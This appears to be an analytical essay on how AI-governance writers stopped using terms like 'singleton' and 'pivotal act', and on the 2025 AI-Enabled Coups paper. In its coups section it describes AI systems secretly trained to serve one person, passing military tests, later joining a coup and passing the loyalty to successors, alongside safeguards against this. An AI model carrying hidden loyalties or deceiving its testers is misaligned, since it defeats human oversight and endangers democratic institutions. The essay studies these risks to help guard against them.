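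That August, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out the questions he thought the new field should study. He defined a decisive strategic advantage once, as an extreme advantage that becomes more likely if moving first helps and if attack is easier than defence. He also recommended Bostrom's chapter of that name. He used neither "singleton" nor "pivotal act", although he thanked Bostrom and Yudkowsky for comments, conversations or related work.

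Dafoe did discuss what those words describe. In a section on how to avoid or end an AI race, he considered four kinds of international body. The weakest would only set safety standards, and the others would add inspections, then enforcement, then direct control of the dangerous technology. The last kind would have a monopoly on strategically important AI and be outside the great powers' control, which comes close to a singleton where AI is concerned. He then asked whether one or several racers could carry out a unilateral "stabilization" of the world without risking catastrophe, nearly the same question Yudkowsky and Ngo would argue about three years later. He also pointed readers to the desirable properties of "a candidate world hegemon".

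"Stabilization" sounds much milder than melting every GPU, though a government subjected to either might see little difference. Dafoe used the word before Yudkowsky gave the GPU example, so he can't have chosen it in response.

The best comparison from after the dispute is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an influential proposal published in July, eight months after ChatGPT came out. It recommended safety standards for the most capable AI models, a duty to register and report their development, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. Two of the six main contributors worked at OpenAI, and Markus Anderljung, one of the two corresponding authors, worked at GovAI. Dafoe and Ngo, who both knew the older vocabulary well, gave feedback on the paper.

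| Document | "Singleton" | "Decisive strategic advantage" | "Pivotal act" | Where one actor's dominance comes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe, 2018 | Absent | Twice: a definition and a chapter title | Absent | As a danger (lasting totalitarianism) and as a possible way to end a race |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Absent | As a side effect of regulation, which could centralise power in licensed companies or let governments abuse it |

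Neither document uses "singleton" or "pivotal act", so the dispute did not cause either term to be dropped between them. "Decisive strategic advantage" appears only twice in the earlier document, once in the title of another writer's chapter, and is absent from the later one.

The two documents also had different purposes. Dafoe wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritized extreme risks, and wanted to interest them in open questions. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a government to adopt specific rules. They wrote about "severe risks to public safety", giving a COVID-scale pandemic as an example, whereas Dafoe had written about human extinction and global tyranny. Their 286 references don't include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Merely avoiding the GPU example would not have required such extensive changes.

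Two documents are far too few to measure a trend, and the absence of a rare word is weak evidence. Suppose that one policy paper in ten would normally use "singleton", and that none would if researchers were avoiding it. A reader who thought avoidance was 50% likely should raise that to only about 53% (0.5/0.95) after reading one paper without the word. Reaching 90% would take 21 such papers in a row, even if they were independent.

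Government documents are an even worse test. The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration were very unlikely to agree at any time on "singleton", a philosopher's term for a world with one ruler. Officials had also avoided this kind of speculation well before the dispute. In a 2016 report on the future of AI, the Obama White House concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy.

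Politicians could still talk about dominance in their own words. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. ACOLA (2019), an Australian body that advises on research policy, published a paper on whether terrorists and other non-state groups could use AI to gain an "absolute advantage" over states. The paper rejected the idea because states have more data and more skilled staff. It was about small groups using commercial technology, so it does little to settle whether a leading AI company could overpower a government. But it shows that policy writers could ask who would dominate without borrowing Bostrom's terms.

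### Reasons researchers have given for their choice of words

Some governance researchers have explained their vocabulary. In 2018, Dafoe preferred "advanced AI" partly because, unlike "AGI", it doesn't commit a writer to the idea of a general intelligence. He also defined "transformative AI" fairly broadly so that his field could contribute to the wider conversation about AI, most of which was not about changes as large as the industrial revolution, but this risked distracting researchers from the most important effects.

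This is close to choosing words for their effect on reputation, since Dafoe wanted people outside his circle to be able to join in. But it happened four years before Critch's posts, and Dafoe described it as a trade-off with a real downside. A field that adopts broader terms to reach more people will probably say less about singletons, even if nobody finds the word embarrassing.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, had a different reason to be careful. In a 2018 paper that Dafoe cited, they argued that calling AI development a "race" for strategic advantage could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they suggested looking for other ways to describe it. Critch later made a similar argument about plans for pivotal acts. Both arguments are about what listeners might do, so they would apply even if nobody thought less of the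 speaker.

Anderljung and colleagues said they avoided "general-purpose AI" because the EU's AI Act and other legislation already used the term, and reusing it could cause confusion. This is an ordinary reason in legal writing. Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) also treats unclear language as the problem. According to its abstract, debates about advanced AI often lack clear terms, and the right definition may depend on whether its purpose is technological, sociotechnical or regulatory. "Singleton" would be a poor regulatory term, because a regulator can count chips or check a licence but can't easily measure whether one agency controls the world.

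None of these people mentioned pivotal acts as a reason. That is only weak evidence against the reputational explanation, because somebody who drops a word to avoid embarrassment has little reason to say so in print. The best evidence would come from drafts and editors' comments, or from authors who wrote for the same audience before and after 2022.

### Other reasons for the change

Researchers could also have lost interest in the idea of one dominant actor, or found other subjects more urgent. Either could happen quickly in such a small field. According to *Components of Strategic Clarity*, part of a 2022 series, many researchers in long-term AI governance didn't know what the others were working on. In *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance*, Maas (2022) planned to explore 15 perspectives, which suggests that the field had no settled view to abandon.

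One reason to lose interest in singletons is that several labs had reached similar levels of capability. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other groups commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had apparently developed a better language model, Gopher, by that December. When Meta gave selected researchers access to LLaMA in 2023, people posted the model online within a week. If rivals catch up this fast, no company looks likely to dominate for long.

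But the same facts support Yudkowsky's premise that many groups will be able to build an AGI soon after the first. They make a lasting lead harder to imagine, and also give people who fear the slowest, least careful group more reason to want one. Fast imitation therefore better explains why researchers might stop predicting a singleton than why they might stop discussing whether somebody should create one.

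Expectations about the speed of progress matter too. Dafoe listed several ways AI could suddenly improve at many tasks at once. For instance, a better algorithm might arrive when huge numbers of computers are already available to run it, or AI systems might start to speed up AI research. He thought sceptics of sudden improvement drew support from history, since technological progress tends to be gradual, uneven and spread across many places. If that continues, some powerful capabilities will arrive long before others, and governments will have time to respond. A researcher who expects this has less use for a term about one actor getting far ahead of everyone else. Dafoe noted that most mainstream thinkers already assumed gradual progress in 2018, so the dispute didn't create this view.

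"Decisive strategic advantage" is also a stronger condition than many arguments about risk require. An AI that destroyed itself along with all of humanity would not have had the advantage as Bostrom defined it, because it would never dominate the world, but the catastrophe would be just as bad. Researchers who care mainly about preventing disasters can therefore use a weaker condition without giving up any of their concern.

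The demand for concrete rules after ChatGPT is probably the simplest explanation for the language of *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper cites a poll from January 2022 in which 52% of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a survey from April 2023 in which 70% did, although the questions may have differed. Legislators wanted to know which companies a law should cover and what it should require of them. The paper suggested that a law might cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold specific enough to write into a bill. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) could then draw on the EU's AI Act, President Biden's order and British guidance to discuss what developers might have to do, such as testing for dangerous capabilities.

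The number of authors may have mattered as well. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24, from AI companies, universities, think tanks and a law firm, and Anderljung and colleagues state that being listed doesn't mean endorsing every claim. Any term that made one of them uncomfortable would have been easy to leave out. Some may have been uncomfortable about pivotal acts, but a corporate lawyer might have objected to "singleton" only because clients wouldn't understand it.

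### The idea under other names

Researchers still discuss dominance, though under other names. Hendrycks and colleagues based their case for deterrence by sabotage on the fear that one state's superintelligence would dominate all other states. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, posted on a forum for alignment researchers, compares three options: Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage and Global Moratorium. It describes Strategic Advantage as the riskiest of the three, but more viable if AI arrives soon or alignment is moderately difficult, particularly when countries are unlikely to cooperate.

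The same analysis suggests that a moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short. Yudkowsky believed both, so on this view he should have preferred a worldwide halt to one actor's dominance. By 2023 he was publicly calling for a halt. His change of emphasis may therefore be partly due to his pessimism about alignment, since a treaty, unlike a pivotal act, doesn't require an aligned AGI.

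The old terms also still appear in informal writing. Pimpale's blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses all three, and describes a pivotal act as using an aligned AI to halt every competing project unilaterally and so "lock in a good future". Critch attacked this narrower meaning, which seems to have become the usual one, and this gives careful writers another reason to avoid the term.

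### AI-enabled coups

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* at Forethought, a research non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argued that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Dafoe had thanked Hadshar, among others, in 2018, and his agenda already contained the central idea. He had warned that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of military officers, whose refusal had historically been one check on leaders.

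Davidson and colleagues extended this to almost everyone a ruler depends on. A coup normally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, many of whom may refuse. AI systems could do these jobs instead, and a head of state could have them built to obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective if the new ruler could replace the strikers with AI.

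Their next concern was secret loyalty. The head of an AI company, or someone else with enough access, could train a system that appears to serve its customers but serves one person. An army might test its robots thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and deploy machines that later join a coup. If such a system helped develop its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use it to gain power step by step until the group could take over. This part is closest to the older debate, because a lab that planned to shut down its rivals would need the same kind of access.

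Davidson and colleagues recommended that AI companies build rules against helping with coups into their systems, including those sold to governments. They wanted independent teams to test whether the systems follow these rules and to look for hidden loyalties. They also said companies should protect their models against tampering, disclose what their most capable systems can do, and give several outside parties access to those systems. They recommended that governments give both the legislature and the executive the expertise to oversee AI projects, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. They advised against merging a country's AI development into one project unless other risks made it necessary.

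They accepted that a powerful leader might remove some of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. They hoped leaders would agree to them early, while nobody knew who could benefit from a coup. This is a sensible way to seek support, but it becomes less promising once one company or president is clearly ahead.

### What changes when dominance is a danger

The technical possibility is much the same in both debates, since an AI that can disable every rival lab could probably disable a good part of an army. But the advice is nearly opposite. Supporters of a pivotal act want a trustworthy group to have overwhelming power for long enough to use it, whereas Davidson and colleagues want nobody to have it, and their safeguards make no exception for good intentions. A well-meaning lab that planned to melt the world's GPUs would need secrecy, exclusive access and an AI willing to break the law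 for its owners. An auditor looking for a coup would find all three and have good reason to stop the lab.

Officials also already regard preventing coups as part of their job. A legislator can ask an army how many suppliers it uses without accepting any theory about AGI. According to Ngo, listeners in policy discussions want to know what a speaker is recommending, and someone who warns about coups is clearly recommending that nobody seize power. But heads of state are among those who might attempt a coup, so a parliament may welcome the research more than a president's office does.

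Treating dominance as a danger doesn't answer Yudkowsky's original question, because if nobody can seize power, there may also be nobody able to stop a careless lab. Anderljung and colleagues worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to too many people, while Davidson and colleagues worried about too few people having them. Measures against these two risks can conflict. Licences may slow the spread of dangerous models but strengthen the companies that hold them, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged.

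Whether one AI project is safer than several depends partly on how likely each project is to lose control of its AI. As an invented example, suppose that a single project has a 10% chance of ending in a coup, while five rival projects keep one another in check and reduce this to 2%. If each project also has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the total risk of disaster is about 14.5% with one project and 24% with five. If the chance of losing control is only 1% per project, the total risk is about 11% with one project and 7% with five.

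Davidson and colleagues could reply that letting outsiders use a system under supervision adds much less danger than having each of them build one. That would favour a few projects with many supervised users, provided the users could tell if a project's owners kept something more powerful for themselves. Dafoe described the underlying conflict in 2018 as one between security and autonomy, and changing the vocabulary doesn't resolve it. People who think alignment is very hard will still want fewer projects and will still have to explain who should control the ones that remain.
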